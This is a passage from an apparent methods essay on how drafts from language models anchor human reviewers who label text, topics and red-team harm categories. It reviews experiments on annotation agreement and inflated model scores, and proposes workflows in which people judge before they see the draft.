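An experiment suggests that people are bad at noticing such gaps. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) showed people a diagram of the reasons why a car might fail to start, with branches such as a weak battery, a faulty fuel system and "all other problems". Some versions left out several branches, so people who saw them should have given "all other problems" a much higher probability to cover the missing causes. They were "quite insensitive to what had been left out". Even experienced mechanics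 raised the probability by only about half as much as they should have.

An "other" category in a harm list may therefore give less protection than it seems to. *Safety Nudges* (2026) describes a tool that warns people about risks in their chatbot conversations. A model sorts the problems into 14 categories and can choose "other" when none fits. If the model nearly always treats one of the 14 as close enough, "other" stays almost empty, and a reviewer could conclude that the list is complete. Ganguli's reviewers, who had no drafts, used "Other" often.

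Models seem to put items that belong elsewhere into broad categories. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) tested a model's sorting of AI risks against a repository that people had coded by hand. The model's mistakes were concentrated in three large classes. It wrongly put 32 risks under malicious actors and misuse, 26 under misinformation, and 22 under system safety and failures. One of the 32 was the risk that people use an ideal system for a purpose its creators did not intend, which the human coders had put under system safety. The categories overlap, so some of the model's choices are defensible, and a reviewer would probably have accepted many of them.

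*Risk and Response in Large Language Models* (2024) ran a clustering program on all of Ganguli's transcripts. The program found 38 topics but did not assign 11,365 transcripts, or 29 per cent, to any of them. A reviewer could approve all 38 topic names without learning anything about those transcripts. Kinds of attack too rare to form a cluster are especially likely to be among them.

### Four policy experts and a list of 22 topics

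The best-known test of drafted lists is *The LLM Effect* (Choi, Akter and colleagues, 2024), in which four experts in international policy looked for the topics in four interviews about AI policy in India. Each interview lasted about an hour, and each expert read two. One pair worked without help. The other pair received 22 topics with definitions, which GPT-4 had drafted from the same interviews, and transcripts in which the model had marked the topic of each paragraph. Each expert first worked alone, then each pair agreed on a list, and finally all four agreed on a joint list.

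| | Unaided pair | Pair with the model's list |
|---|---|---|
| Topics each expert listed | 14 and 21 | 14 and 12 |
| Topics both experts listed | 8 | 6 |
| Different topics in total | 27 | 20 |
| Topics on the pair's agreed list | 27 | 12 |

The aided pair took most of their topics from the model's list, mainly merging or deleting entries and rarely adding their own. The joint list had 20 topics. Eight matched the model's, five combined two or more of its topics, and two were parts of a broader one. The other five were missing from the model's list: civil society advocacy, policing and surveillance, policy institutions, academia and transportation. The unaided pair had considered all five important.

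The contrast between 27 and 12 exaggerates the effect of the draft. The unaided pair reached 27 by keeping every topic that either of them had listed, while the aided pair reduced 20 topics to 12. Before those discussions, the unaided experts had listed 14 and 21 topics and the aided experts 14 and 12, so much of the difference came from one person. With two people on each side, nobody can tell whether the draft shortened the aided pair's list or the unaided pair included someone who likes fine distinctions. A longer list also isn't always better, and all four experts together settled on 20 topics.

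The unaided experts knew that the other two had a model's suggestions, which may have spurred them to look harder and so widened the gap between the pairs. But the instructions gave all four experts two example topics, one on start-ups and one on data privacy, that match entries in the model's list word for word. Seeing these examples probably helped the unaided pair and narrowed the gap.

The breadth of the model's list was also partly deliberate. Choi prompted GPT-4 to make its labels "as generalizable as possible" and broad enough to hold later subtopics, and used a second prompt to merge near-duplicates. A team that asked for narrow categories might get them, but it would then have more names to review.

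Choi and colleagues had the experts think aloud. Those given the model's labels at first questioned how general they were, but grew comfortable with them and found that many matched their own thoughts. Their comments are consistent with both learning from the labels and anchoring on them. When the four experts met, they changed the model's label "Gender Studies", which names an academic field, to "Gender Issues". They also argued hard for keeping policing and surveillance. Anyone reading the model's list could challenge a bad name, but someone had to raise the missing category, and that happened because two experts had worked without the list.

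### Labelling new transcripts from the agreed list

In the second stage, the experts assigned the 20 agreed topics to paragraphs in four new interviews. Each expert labelled one interview without help and another that GPT-4 had already labelled, where they could keep, delete or add labels. Choi and colleagues then measured the model's precision and recall against the experts' labels.

| | Experts without drafts | Experts with drafts |
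|---|---|---|
| Model's precision | 44.0% | 71.4% |
| Model's recall | 57.7% | 79.5% |
| Agreement with the model (Cohen's kappa) | 43.9% | 71.5% |
| Words labelled per minute | 96.4 | 225.0 |

The model's labels were the same in both columns, so only the experts' labels changed. The higher precision means that experts accepted labels they would not have chosen alone, and the rise in recall suggests that they also added fewer of their own. For every 100 labels from the model, experts without drafts gave the same label 44 times. Those 44 were 57.7 per cent of the experts' labels, so they also gave about 32 that the model had not. With drafts, they kept 71 of the model's labels and added about 18. If they had still added 32, recall would have risen only to about 69 per cent. By the same calculation, the number of added labels fell in all four interviews, though only slightly in one.

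Some of those missing labels may be harmless. An expert who would have labeled a paragraph "data protection" on her own might accept the model's "cybersecurity" as close enough. She would then add one label fewer without overlooking anything. The calculation can't separate this kind of substitution from the omissions that Levy's clinicians made when software had already marked part of a note.

All four experts' agreement with the model rose, but by very different amounts. One expert's rose from 29 to 84 per cent, and the others' from 37 to 71, from 50 to 69 and from 60 to 62. Each expert labelled a different interview in each condition, so differences between the interviews may explain part of each change. Choi and colleagues report an extremely small probability that chance explains the overall rise, but they treat each of about 176 paragraphs per condition as a separate observation. Paragraphs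 labelled by the same person are not independent, and only four people did the labelling.

The speed figures leave out one expert who was interrupted throughout. That expert was slower with drafts, at 208 words a minute against 251 without. Including all four experts would cut the gain from 133 to about 64 per cent. The expert who sped up most, from 87 to 330 words a minute, was also the one whose agreement hardly changed. This person apparently used the drafts to work faster without giving up much independent judgment, so a team would need more evidence than speed to conclude that a reviewer is anchored.

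All four experts said afterwards that they preferred working with the model's suggestions. Nobody established the right labels for the interviews, so the experiment shows how far the experts moved towards the model but not whether their labels became worse.

### A warning about bias

Two members of Choi's team later repeated the design and added a warning. Akter, Hunter and colleagues (2025), in *Costs and Benefits of AI-Enabled Topic Modeling in P-20 Research*, used improvement plans that Missouri principals had written for their schools. Six analysts, working in pairs, first looked for topics in the same 11 plans. One pair worked unaided, another had a list of eight topics from GPT-4o-mini, and the third had the same list with a notice. In the notice, the researchers explained anchoring, said that they had found evidence of it, and asked the analysts to be "extra critical". The fourth condition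 was the model alone.

| | Unaided | With drafts | With drafts and warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topics on the pair's list | 15 | 8 | 11 |
| Of these, also on the model's list | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Of these, not on the model's list | 11 | 5 | 4 |
| Agreement with the model's labels, second stage | 54.6% | 73.4% | 71.4% |
| Agreement between analysts (kappa), second stage | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.69 |

The warned pair wrote a longer list than the other aided pair, mainly because they kept seven of the model's eight topics. They added only four topics that were not in its draft, compared with 11 from the unaided pair. These counts depend on which topics Akter and colleagues treated as the same, and each comes from two people. But there is no sign in them that the warning led anyone to look harder for topics missing from the draft.

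In the second stage, five analysts labelled 12 new plans using an agreed list of 13 topics, and each worked under all three conditions. The warning lowered agreement with the model by only two points, leaving it 17 points above the unaided level. Similarly, a warning in training did not help Skitka's students notice unannounced cockpit events. The analysts also agreed more with one another when they had drafts, perhaps because they had all seen the same suggestions.

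Analysts worked fastest when they had drafts and a warning, at 90 words a minute, compared with 74 when unaided and 71 with drafts alone. Akter and colleagues think the analysts may have relied on the drafts despite the warning. Practice is at least as likely an explanation, because the analysts went through the conditions in the same order and the one with the warning came last.

Akter and colleagues, however, found no significant difference between conditions in how often analysts assigned each of the 13 topics. They conclude that analysts did not rely on the model too much and that anchoring need not change which topics people choose. But analysts can assign a topic equally often in two conditions and still assign it to different paragraphs, so agreement with the model could rise without much change in the totals.

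The comparison was also too small to detect moderate losses. Unaided analysts found attendance in about 31 per cent of the passages, and analysts with drafts found it 3.6 percentage points less often, with a margin of error of about 13 points. Analysts with drafts used 11 of the 13 topics less often than unaided analysts, and the model alone used 12 less often. When analysts with drafts were also given the warning, they used only six less often. The warning may therefore have helped in a way that does not appear in the agreement figures, although none of these differences is significant on its own. Everyone in this stage worked from the agreed list, so the comparison does not test whether a drafted list leaves topics out.

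### Whether newer models draft better lists

GPT-4 and GPT-4o-mini are old models, and some of the gap between their lists and people's may have closed since. *LLMs for Survey Text Analysis* (2026) compared GPT-5 with people who sorted survey answers into codes and then into themes. It measured agreement between groupings with the adjusted Rand index, where 0 is chance and 1 is identical. GPT-5 scored 0.61 against people on codes and 0.54 on themes, while people's own consistency was 0.68. GPT-5 was therefore close to the human level on codes but further below it on themes, the step most like naming clusters.

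Other comparisons suggest that models still make fewer distinctions than people. *Designing an Auditable LLM-Supported Workflow for Qualitative Thematic Analysis* (2026) found that its model assigned about as many codes to each passage as people did, but grouped them into fewer and much larger themes. In *Human vs. LLM-Based Thematic Analysis for Digital Mental Health Research* (2025), a trained researcher produced 7 main codes with 65 subcodes, and the models produced 10 main codes with 22 subcodes. Almost everything in the models' codebook also appeared in the researcher's in some form, so a reviewer comparing the two would find little to call wrong in the models' version.

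Reviewers may also approve most of a model's cluster names because the names are good. In *Large Language Models in Thematic Analysis* (2025), four evaluators chose between codes written by people and codes written by a model without knowing which was which. They picked the model's codes 58 times out of 95 and described them as concise and specific. Since they did not know the source, neither trust in AI nor a first impression of the model's answer can explain the preference. But the evaluators judged codes for passages they had been given, and a model can name each passage well and still leave a topic off the list.

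This distinction matters for a common division of labour, in which people code by hand and the model only drafts themes. *LLM-Assisted Thematic Analysis* (2025) reports that one group of researchers recommended this approach because people could better control the abstraction at the theme stage. People would at least have read the material closely before they saw a draft. But drafting themes is also where GPT-5 agreed least with people, and where GPT-4's list left out five topics that experts wanted.

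### Lists of harms

No published experiment seems to have compared a harm taxonomy that people approved from a model's draft with one made by people who had not seen a draft. The closest experiment is in *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia, 2026), where 54 people in ten workshops listed the benefits and risks of an AI system and ways to reduce the risks. Six teams considered a companion chatbot and four considered software for allocating donated kidneys. Half the teams could ask a tool based on GPT-4.1 for hints, new ideas or help grouping what they had written.

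Teams with the tool produced 48 per cent more entries on the chatbot, the opposite of what happened to Choi's aided pair, but most of the extra entries were benefits and mitigations. They listed 96 chatbot risks, compared with 80 for teams without the tool, and 46 risks for the kidney software, compared with 42. Outside raters judged the aided teams' chatbot risks more plausible and more severe, but no more novel. Govers and colleagues also observed that people's own risks were more often about society and the long term, while the tool's risks were mostly about what the model could or couldn't do.

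The aided teams probably did better than Choi's aided experts because they did not start from a finished list. Participants found an earlier version of the tool intrusive because it volunteered ideas, so the final version waited for a request. Teams mostly turned to it when they ran out of ideas or time, and less than a quarter of their ideas came directly from it. One participant admitted that the group became less critical of the tool's suggestions under time pressure. A red-team reviewer who has to approve 24 cluster names before a deadline is under time pressure from the start, and also begins with the model's finished list.

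*The AI risk repository* (2024) shows how people can find a gap in a list of harms. One researcher used a working taxonomy of AI risks to label 100 further risks. After discussing the results, the team added several subcategories, including one for violations of the welfare and rights of AI systems, which they called a minor theme. They found that gap by trying to place individual risks in the taxonomy, a step missing when a person only reads a list and asks whether it looks sensible.

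### What the missing topics imply for new hazards

Choi and colleagues explain the five missing topics by their low frequency. The experts had assigned them to these shares of the interviews:

| Topic missing from the model's list | First four interviews | Next four interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Civil society advocacy | 16.4% | 5.1% |
| Policing and surveillance | 6.0% | 7.3% |
| Policy institutions | 5.5% | 6.7% |
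| Academia | 3.6% | 2.3% |
| Transportation | 1.8% | 2.3% |

Transportation and academia were rare, but civil society advocacy was not, at least in the interviews the model used to draft its list. If these are shares of all the labels the experts gave, the average topic on a list of 20 would have 5 per cent, so the missing topics were about as common as the rest. The school plans give a clearer example. The model's list omitted attendance, but unaided analysts later found it in nearly a third of the passages in similar plans. A team therefore can't assume that a drafted list lacks only small categories.

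GPT-4 may instead have organized its list on a different principle from the experts. Three of the five missing topics (civil society, policy institutions and universities) concern who takes part in policy, while GPT-4's list consisted mostly of subjects such as health, agriculture and cybersecurity. Five topics are too few to prove a pattern, but harm lists have the same weakness when they sort attacks only by subject. A list that covers fraud, privacy and violence can look complete yet have no category for the victim's age or for an attack carried out through someone else's AI assistant.

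Rarity would make the problem worse in red teaming. Ten attacks of a new kind among 10,000 make up 0.1 per cent, a far smaller share than even transportation had. GPT-4 read every interview in full before it drafted its topics, but a model that names clusters from samples may never read an example of the new attack.

A small category can also matter more than its size suggests. The experts defended the policing and surveillance category, although it took up little of the interviews, because they knew what it meant for the people affected, which a count of paragraphs could not show. The gap between frequency and importance can be even wider for harms, since one successful attack of a new kind may do more damage than hundreds of familiar ones.

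Broad categories do let a team file a new attack without rewriting the codebook, and reviewers can apply a short list more quickly. A safety filter trained on "attempts to obtain private information" might even catch some hidden-text attacks. But once a drafted list becomes the codebook, later labels can't show what is missing from it. Choi's labelling prompt restricted the model to topics on the list. If that list had been GPT-4's own 22 topics, paragraphs about police surveillance would probably have gone under "AI and ethics" or "technology governance". Those names fit well enough for a reviewer to accept, and the final counts would have shown no discussion of policing in the interviews.

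## What reviewer agreement shows about the model

Teams often defend a set of reviewed labels by citing how much the reviewers agreed with one another and with the model. Both figures can be good evidence when people label separately, because people who work alone seldom all make the same mistake. But reviewers who have seen the model's suggested labels can easily share its mistakes, and then both figures rise whether or not the labels are right.

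### Why extra approvals add so little

In the invented campaign of 1,000 attacks, 20 per cent of the drafts are wrong. Suppose several people judge each attack without consulting one another, and behave like the people in that example. The table gives the share of wrong drafts among those everyone chose.

| People who all chose the draft's label | Still wrong, if they saw the draft | Still wrong, if they labelled blind |
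|---|---|---|
| None yet | 20% | 20% |
| One | 13% | 4% |
| Two | 9% | 0.6% |
| Three | 5.5% | 0.1% |

A single matching blind label is better evidence than three approvals from people who saw the draft. The last column is too optimistic because attacks that mislead a model also tend to mislead people, so blind labellers would share more of the model's mistakes than this calculation assumes. But some of their mistakes would differ from the model's, while reviewers who have seen the draft keep being drawn to the mistake it contains.

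A majority vote can make reviewers more likely to accept a wrong label. In the example, each reviewer accepts a wrong draft label 60 per cent of the time, so a majority of five would accept it about 68 per cent of the time. Blind labellers would each choose the same wrong label 15 per cent of the time, and a majority of five would choose it only about 3 per cent of the time.

Agreement can also rise while accuracy falls. In the campaign, two blind labellers would agree on about 82 per cent of the attacks and two reviewers with drafts would agree on about 86 per cent, even though accuracy drops from 90 to 85.5 per cent. Cohen's kappa doesn't solve this, because it corrects only for chance agreement, not for agreement that comes from reading the same suggestion.

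Rejections are much more informative than acceptances. The reviewers in the campaign reject 100 drafts, and 80 of those drafts are wrong. Reviewers usually have a reason to overrule a draft, but they may accept one without having noticed anything about it.

### Five people and one list of tags

Schroeder and colleagues measured how shared suggestions affect agreement. Besides the 200 New York excerpts, they used 200 from conversations held in Boston before its 2021 mayoral election, with a codebook of 41 labels. Five crowdworkers labelled each excerpt, and each worker labelled about 20.

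One New York group worked blind. Three others saw GPT-4's tags, one as a plain list, one as a list labeled as coming from AI, and one as answers already highlighted on the form. A fifth group saw a plain list from Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta. In Boston, one group worked blind and one saw GPT-4's plain list. The full paper reports 410 annotators, but the abstract in the conference record gives 350. The design requires 350, since seven groups each had to produce 1,000 annotations at 20 a person. The 410 may include people who finished only part of a task or took part in a preliminary test of agreement.

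The next table shows what share of a model's suggested tags the New York annotators also chose, by how many of the five had to agree.

| Annotators who chose the tag | GPT-4's tags, labelled blind | GPT-4's tags, with suggestions | Llama's tags, with suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least three | 40% | 81–87% | 65% |
| At least four | 24% | 56–65% | 53% |
| All five | 8% | 28–38% | 30% |

The ranges cover the three ways of showing GPT-4's tags. Highlighting the answers in advance produced the 38 per cent, so the form's design alone can change how unanimous a group looks. The bottom row covers only tags that a model suggested, so it does not measure consensus in general. It leaves out tags that all five people chose unprompted and excerpts where they all agreed that no tag applied.

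Reviewers did not simply copy GPT-4's list. Even on the highlighted form, 62 per cent of its tags were left out by at least one of the five reviewers. The majority vote removed most of that disagreement from the record. Among the tags that won a majority, roughly four in five had a dissenter when reviewers did not see GPT-4's suggestions, and between a half and two thirds had one when they did.

Schroeder and colleagues predicted that suggestions would speed annotators up, but annotators who saw them took longer. In New York, annotators without suggestions took 54 seconds per excerpt, compared with 66 on the highlighted form, 78 or 79 with GPT-4's lists and 91 with Llama's. In Boston, annotators took 72 seconds without suggestions and 84 with them. But the groups with suggestions also had to answer a question about how helpful the suggestions were. That question could account for the 12 extra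 seconds in Boston and on the highlighted form, though probably not for the 37 extra seconds with Llama's list. The experiment therefore can't show whether suggestions slowed the labelling itself.

The suggestions made people more confident. All the New York groups that saw them trusted their answers more and felt better able to explain the community's concerns. The Boston results were similar, though not on every question. Scores on the built-in comprehension questions did not improve, so a red team should be wary of using its reviewers' confidence to decide which labels need a second look.

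Schroeder and colleagues gave crowdworkers a deliberately ambiguous task, and they suggest that specialists might be less swayed by the model's labels. But expertise offers no guarantee, since Choi's four policy experts also agreed far more with GPT-4 when they saw its labels first. A clear codebook would probably help more, because people labelling without the model's suggestions would agree more often with one another and with the model, so seeing the suggestions would change fewer of their labels.

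### Scoring a model on labels it drafted

Developers normally test a labelling model by comparing its output with human labels. If the people who made those labels started from the model's suggestions, the test partly compares the model with itself.

Schroeder and colleagues averaged GPT-4's F1 scores across the 20 New York labels. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the majority labels of blind annotators, and the same output scored 0.79 against the majority labels of people who had seen its plain list. Llama's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79 on labels made with its own suggestions. Neither model had improved, but a team that saw only the higher scores would think both were good at a task on which unaided people disagreed with them more often than not.

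The inflation varied greatly from label to label.

| New York label | GPT-4's F1 on blind labels | GPT-4's F1 on labels made with its suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Health education and support | 0.20 | 0.76 |
| Trust, rapport and relationships | 0.28 | 0.82 |
| Basing decisions on data | 0.36 | 0.81 |
| Mistrust or skepticism (of the vaccine) | 0.65 | 0.94 |
| Discussion of post-pandemic future | 0.81 | 0.81 |

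Scores tended to rise most where the model and unaided people had agreed least. On the last label they already agreed, so the suggestions changed nothing. On the first, Schroeder and colleagues think GPT-4 may have used a different definition of health education. If so, the reviewers adopted the model's definition along with its tags, and the 0.76 mostly measures how closely they followed it. The same could happen with a loosely defined harm category such as "manipulation".

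The label "Basing decisions on data" shows how this happens. A majority applied it to four excerpts when working blind and to 19 after seeing GPT-4's list. An appendix to the paper says GPT-4 applied it 12 times, but with 12 tags the model could not have scored above 0.77 on the reviewed labels, and the reported score is 0.81. Both scores in the table fit a count of 18. In that case, GPT-4 tagged all four excerpts that blind annotators chose and 14 others, and reviewers accepted 15 of its 18 tags and added four. Its precision on this label would be 22 per cent against the blind labels and 83 per cent against the reviewed ones. The reviewed total of 19 would be close to the model's total, so an analyst who counted the human-approved labels would largely be counting GPT-4's suggestions.

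Five crowdworkers can also miss a theme that is there, so GPT-4 may have been right about some of the 14. The rise from 0.47 to 0.79 can't show which group was closer to the truth.

In the invented campaign, the model is right on 80 per cent of the attacks. Blind labels would give it a score of 78 per cent, close to the truth, but reviewed labels would give it 90 per cent, making its error rate look half as large as it is. The score from reviewed labels would also rise whenever reviewers became less careful, and a developer could easily mistake that rise for an improvement in the model.

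Reviewed labels also distort comparisons between models. GPT-4 and Llama scored almost the same on blind labels. But Llama scored only 0.62 when Schroeder and colleagues compared it with GPT-4's tags, so it would probably score well below GPT-4 on labels that closely follow GPT-4's. That score is still higher than either model's score against blind annotators. Two models that agree may therefore share an interpretation of the codebook that people don't, so a second model's agreement adds less assurance than it seems to.

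The Polish safety dataset from Krasnodębska's team raises similar problems in a setting much closer to red teaming. If its three annotators were already correcting Llama Guard's labels on their first 100 items, as the described procedure suggests, some of their close agreement came from starting with the same labels. A rival filter tested on the finished dataset would also lose points for giving the right label wherever the annotators had left one of Llama Guard's errors in place.

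### The same annotators, first alone and then with drafts

Schroeder used different people in each group, whereas Francis, Leuzinger and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT, why can't anyone afford a house?*, followed the same annotators through two rounds. The annotators labelled social media comments about the housing market for how concerned the writer was, which factors affected affordability, and what the writer thought was making things better or worse. They worked alone in the first round and corrected a language model's labels in the second.

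Agreement was much higher in the second round. Label frequencies changed significantly, and so did the combinations of labels. The change in combinations matters for harm labels because a reviewer who stops adding "targets vulnerable people" to "fraud" changes how often the two occur together, even if the fraud count stays the same.

Because the study followed the same people, a difference in agreement can't come from one group being more agreeable or careful than another. But everyone worked alone first, so they had already practised by the time they saw the drafts. After one round, annotators know the categories better and may have settled on similar ways to handle awkward comments, which could have raised agreement even without drafts. Having half the annotators start with drafts would have separated the two effects.

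Francis and colleagues can also partly answer the objection that the comments in the second round might have been different in kind. The model's own labels did not shift in a similar way between the rounds, as they probably would have if the comments had changed much. This check can't rule out an effect of practice on the reviewers, because the model had no earlier round to learn from. Francis and colleagues conclude that drafts erode human subjectivity, which is plausible, especially alongside Schroeder's comparison of separate groups, but their design alone doesn't establish it.

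### A pilot that found faster work and no drift

Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and Blanco-Murillo (2026), in *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?*, found a more reassuring result with video. Eighteen university volunteers marked where events began and ended in ambiguous clips, mostly surveillance-style footage, then named each event and marked it as normal or abnormal. Each volunteer labelled five clips from scratch and five with segments and labels suggested by a program, and the researchers balanced the order of the two conditions. This gave 180 sessions on 30 clips, with six people per clip.

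Suggestions cut the average time from 190 seconds to 146, or by 23 per cent, and 13 of the 18 volunteers worked faster with them. After allowing for differences between people and clips, the plausible range for the reduction is 12 to 33 per cent. The task may explain the contrast with Schroeder's crowdworkers. A program can do the fiddly work of drawing segments on a timeline, but it can't reduce the time people need to read an excerpt. Red-team review is more like the reading task.

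Volunteers who were given suggestions also agreed more with one another. Their adjusted mutual information, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for identical labelling, was 0.67, compared with 0.62 for volunteers without suggestions. Agreement with a consensus of the volunteers was about the same in both conditions, at 0.64 and 0.63. Gutiérrez and colleagues took this as a sign that the program had mainly made the timing of events more consistent, without moving people away from the human consensus.

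Agreement with the consensus is a weak test of whether suggestions misled people. *An Evaluation of Hybrid Annotation Workflows on High-Ambiguity Spatiotemporal Video Footage* (Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the work, explains that three of the six people on each clip had suggestions. The consensus pooled all six, including the person whose work it was used to score. Suppose the three with suggestions all divide a clip one way, and the other three all divide it another way. Each group supplies half of the consensus, so both match it equally well, however far apart they are. Misled volunteers would have pulled the consensus toward their own answers, so their match with it need not have dropped, contrary to what the earlier version argues.

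The measure's second weakness is that mutual information depends on how two people divide up the time and ignores the labels they give the parts. If one volunteer calls the last twenty seconds of a clip a robbery and another calls them a fight, they can still score a perfect 1. Suggestions could therefore change many of the labels without lowering the score, and a team that reviews harm labels worries about those changes.

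Gutiérrez and colleagues also compared how varied the labels were in each condition, using entropy, which is higher when labels are spread more evenly. Entropy hardly changed. For event names it was 1.17 with suggestions and 1.18 without, and for normal and abnormal it was 0.60 with suggestions and 0.64 without. But they calculated it from the share of each clip's running time that carried each label, pooled over the volunteers. A clip that everyone agrees is half normal and half abnormal therefore gets the highest possible score for those two labels. Because entropy depends on both the variety of events in a clip and disagreement about them, similar values don't show that volunteers disagreed as much with suggestions as without.

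There is better evidence that people stayed alert. Volunteers left only 24 per cent of the suggested segments untouched, relabelled 50 per cent, and switched 32 per cent between normal and abnormal. The setup probably encouraged this, because they had to watch the whole clip before they began and copy each suggestion into their own workspace before they could edit it. Accepting a suggestion therefore took some work, whereas most tools for reviewing harm labels let people accept a draft with a click.

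Gutiérrez and colleagues became more cautious between the two versions. In the first, they claim that the suggestions filtered out noise without changing what people meant. In the second, they call the consensus a diagnostic and say that the results don't prove that all meaningful disagreement survived. The researchers could use the raw sessions to take the question further, by scoring both groups only against volunteers who had worked without suggestions and comparing names as well as timing. The reference would then no longer hide any drift towards the program.

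### When lost disagreement matters

Some disagreement between reviewers is not worth preserving. In the video pilot, the end times that volunteers gave for the same event varied much less with suggestions, and little is lost if they no longer disagree by a second about when a scuffle ended. Beck's dissertation has a clearer case, in which annotators labelled texts for hate speech differently depending on whether the questions appeared on one screen or two. The number of screens has no bearing on whether a text is hateful, so that variation is noise, and a draft that reduced it would do no harm.

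The same experiment found that labels also varied with the annotator's first language, and this variation is harder to dismiss. Some of those annotators may have made errors because they missed an idiom. Others may have recognised an insult that most readers passed over, or known that an offensive-looking phrase was harmless among the people who use it.

An attack might ask for a comic monologue in the voice of an immigrant cleaner with a heavy accent. Of ten people who label it without seeing a model's draft label, eight might find no harm and two might choose "hate". If the reviewers see a draft that says "no harm", perhaps nine or all ten accept it. The majority label is the same either way. But if the two who chose "hate" see this kind of harm consistently, the team has lost its only evidence that some readers would find the monologue degrading, and a filter trained on the reviewed labels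 will learn that such requests are safe.

A team can often tell noise from a minority view by checking who dissents. Suppose the same ten people label ten attacks of this kind blind, and a fifth of all their labels are "hate". If those labels are noise, each person will have given about two of them, and the chance that a given person gave eight or more is less than one in 10,000. If two people gave nearly all the "hate" labels, they are applying a different standard.

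The two annotators may be consistent but wrong, since both may have misread the codebook in the same way. If its definition clearly excludes accents and stereotypes, their labels are errors for the team's purposes. If the definition doesn't settle the question, their labels point to a gap in it, and someone with authority over the codebook has to decide. This check works only on blind labels with the annotators' identities attached. Drafts sway both annotators who slipped and those who see a harm that others don't, and a file that stores only the majority label omits both groups' dissenting labels.

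The workshop that published the housing study exists partly because of this problem. In NLPerspectives' *Next edition*, its organisers argue that relying on a single "ground truth" can erase minority voices, and they name abuse detection as a task on which several views may be equally valid. Such views are also useful in red-team labelling, because the people who find a monologue degrading include those it targets, and a developer wants to hear from them before the public does.

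Some evidence goes against the fear that drafts push everyone towards the majority's opinion. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) compared models' labels with people's on four contentious tasks and found that the models did not disagree substantially more with some demographic groups than with others. The choice of model, the wording of the prompt, and the amount of disagreement among the people themselves predicted a model's agreement with them far better than demographic group did. The paper concludes that teams need not worry much about under-representing particular groups when a model does the labelling.

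That result concerns whose views a model's labels resemble, so it leaves open how reading those labels affects people. A draft equally close to every group's views still gives all the groups the same starting point. Demographic groups are also a coarse way to look for minority views, because the two people who object to the monologue might share an experience that a survey of age, gender and ethnicity doesn't record, such as having worked as cleaners. And if models match people least well where people disagree with one another, as one would expect, drafts will have the most room to change labels on the attacks where a dissenting label is most likely to be informative.

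## Workflows that keep the human judgment independent

A dissenting label reaches the record only if someone forms a view before seeing the model's draft and the team keeps that view. Teams can arrange the work so that this happens, or at least find out how often it doesn't. Census and health statistics offices faced the same choice long before language models existed. They had one person assign a code and another approve it, and they measured what the second person missed.

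### Judging first and seeing the draft afterwards

The smallest change to ordinary review is to have the reviewer submit her own labels before she sees the model's draft, and let her revise them afterwards. With the fake bank message, she would have to make up her mind about the elderly customer before she saw the word "fraud" on her screen.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this order on 199 crowdworkers. Participants saw a photograph of a meal and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar, choosing both from lists of about ten. A simulated AI made suggestions, some of them wrong. In two conditions, its suggestion and reasons appeared immediately. In three others, participants had to decide first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it. Psychologists call such obstacles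 cognitive forcing functions because they interrupt quick judgments and push people to think the problem through.

Taken together, the three obstacles made people follow fewer wrong suggestions than they did when the advice appeared immediately. People still followed some wrong advice on meals they would have judged better alone. Participants gave their worst ratings to the designs that worked best. The obstacles mainly helped people who scored high on need for cognition, roughly the enjoyment of mental effort, so a tired or bored team may gain less.

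*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) comes closer to harm labelling, because its experts worked through a long list of possible labels. Nineteen veterinary radiologists at the pet healthcare company Mars decided which of 33 findings appeared in each of 40 dog X-rays. Some saw the AI's answers and confidence scores from the start, while others gave provisional answers first. Those who answered first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. They took no longer, and they rarely changed an answer after seeing that the AI's differed.

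Answering first therefore kept radiologists from following good advice as well as bad. Although the AI was more accurate than the radiologists, the group that saw its verdicts at once gained only slightly, because they also followed its mistakes. The order made little difference on findings that threatened the animal's life, which is mildly reassuring for the most serious harm categories.

In the invented campaign of 1,000 attacks, the reviewer's blind label and the model's draft differ on 200, and the reviewer is right on 150 of those and the model on 50. A reviewer who never revises her blind label ends with 900 right labels, 45 more than in ordinary review. Revising helps only if she is more than three times as likely to give up a wrong label as a right one. If the model were instead right on 950 attacks, and people's accuracy on right and wrong drafts stayed the same, its drafts could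 correct about 59 of her labels and spoil about 38, so never revising would lose a real benefit.

In the X-ray study, every finding started at "no", and only 7 per cent of the findings were present, so an untouched default was usually correct and looked the same as a considered judgment. A red team that wants evidence about missing labels should make labellers answer yes or no for each category, at least on a sample. The radiologists who answered first were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when the AI disagreed with them, apparently because they had already committed to an answer. The tool should therefore send disagreements to another person automatically.

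### Separate labels and an adjudicator

Ordinary draft review is a form of dependent verification. In independent verification, a second coder works without seeing the first code, a program compares the two, and a rule or a third person settles any difference. *Quality Control of Coding Operations at Statistics Sweden* (Lyberg, 1986) describes how the agency came to distrust dependent verification.

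The agency had used dependent checking for the 1965 census without considering an alternative. Two years later, three especially skilled coders each recoded a sample alone, and their majority answer was treated as correct. On a person's relationship to the head of the household, an easy variable, dependent checkers had cut the errors from 19 to 9 in about 1,150 cases, or by roughly half. On industry, a harder variable that needed a three-digit code, they had cut the errors from 80 to 53 in about 550 cases, or by roughly a third. Lyberg cautions that these results may exaggerate how many errors the checkers missed, since some of the "errors" matched what one of the three skilled coders had chosen. The agency still adopted a rule of thumb that half of all wrong codes survive a dependent check.

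In *A Methodological Study of Quality Control Procedures for Mortality Medical Coding*, Harris and French (1980) had several people recode nearly 9,000 American death certificates on which coders had already classified the causes of death. After adjustment for her own mistakes, an expert working alone put the original coders' error rate at 4.27 per cent, or 1,180 errors. Ten of the office's better coders then acted as dependent checkers. They missed 369 of the errors, or 31 per cent, at the low end of the 30 to 70 per cent in earlier studies. They also marked 357 correct codes as wrong. The two kinds of mistake nearly cancelled, so the checkers reported an error rate of 4.24 per cent, and comparing only the two rates would have made the checking look almost perfect.

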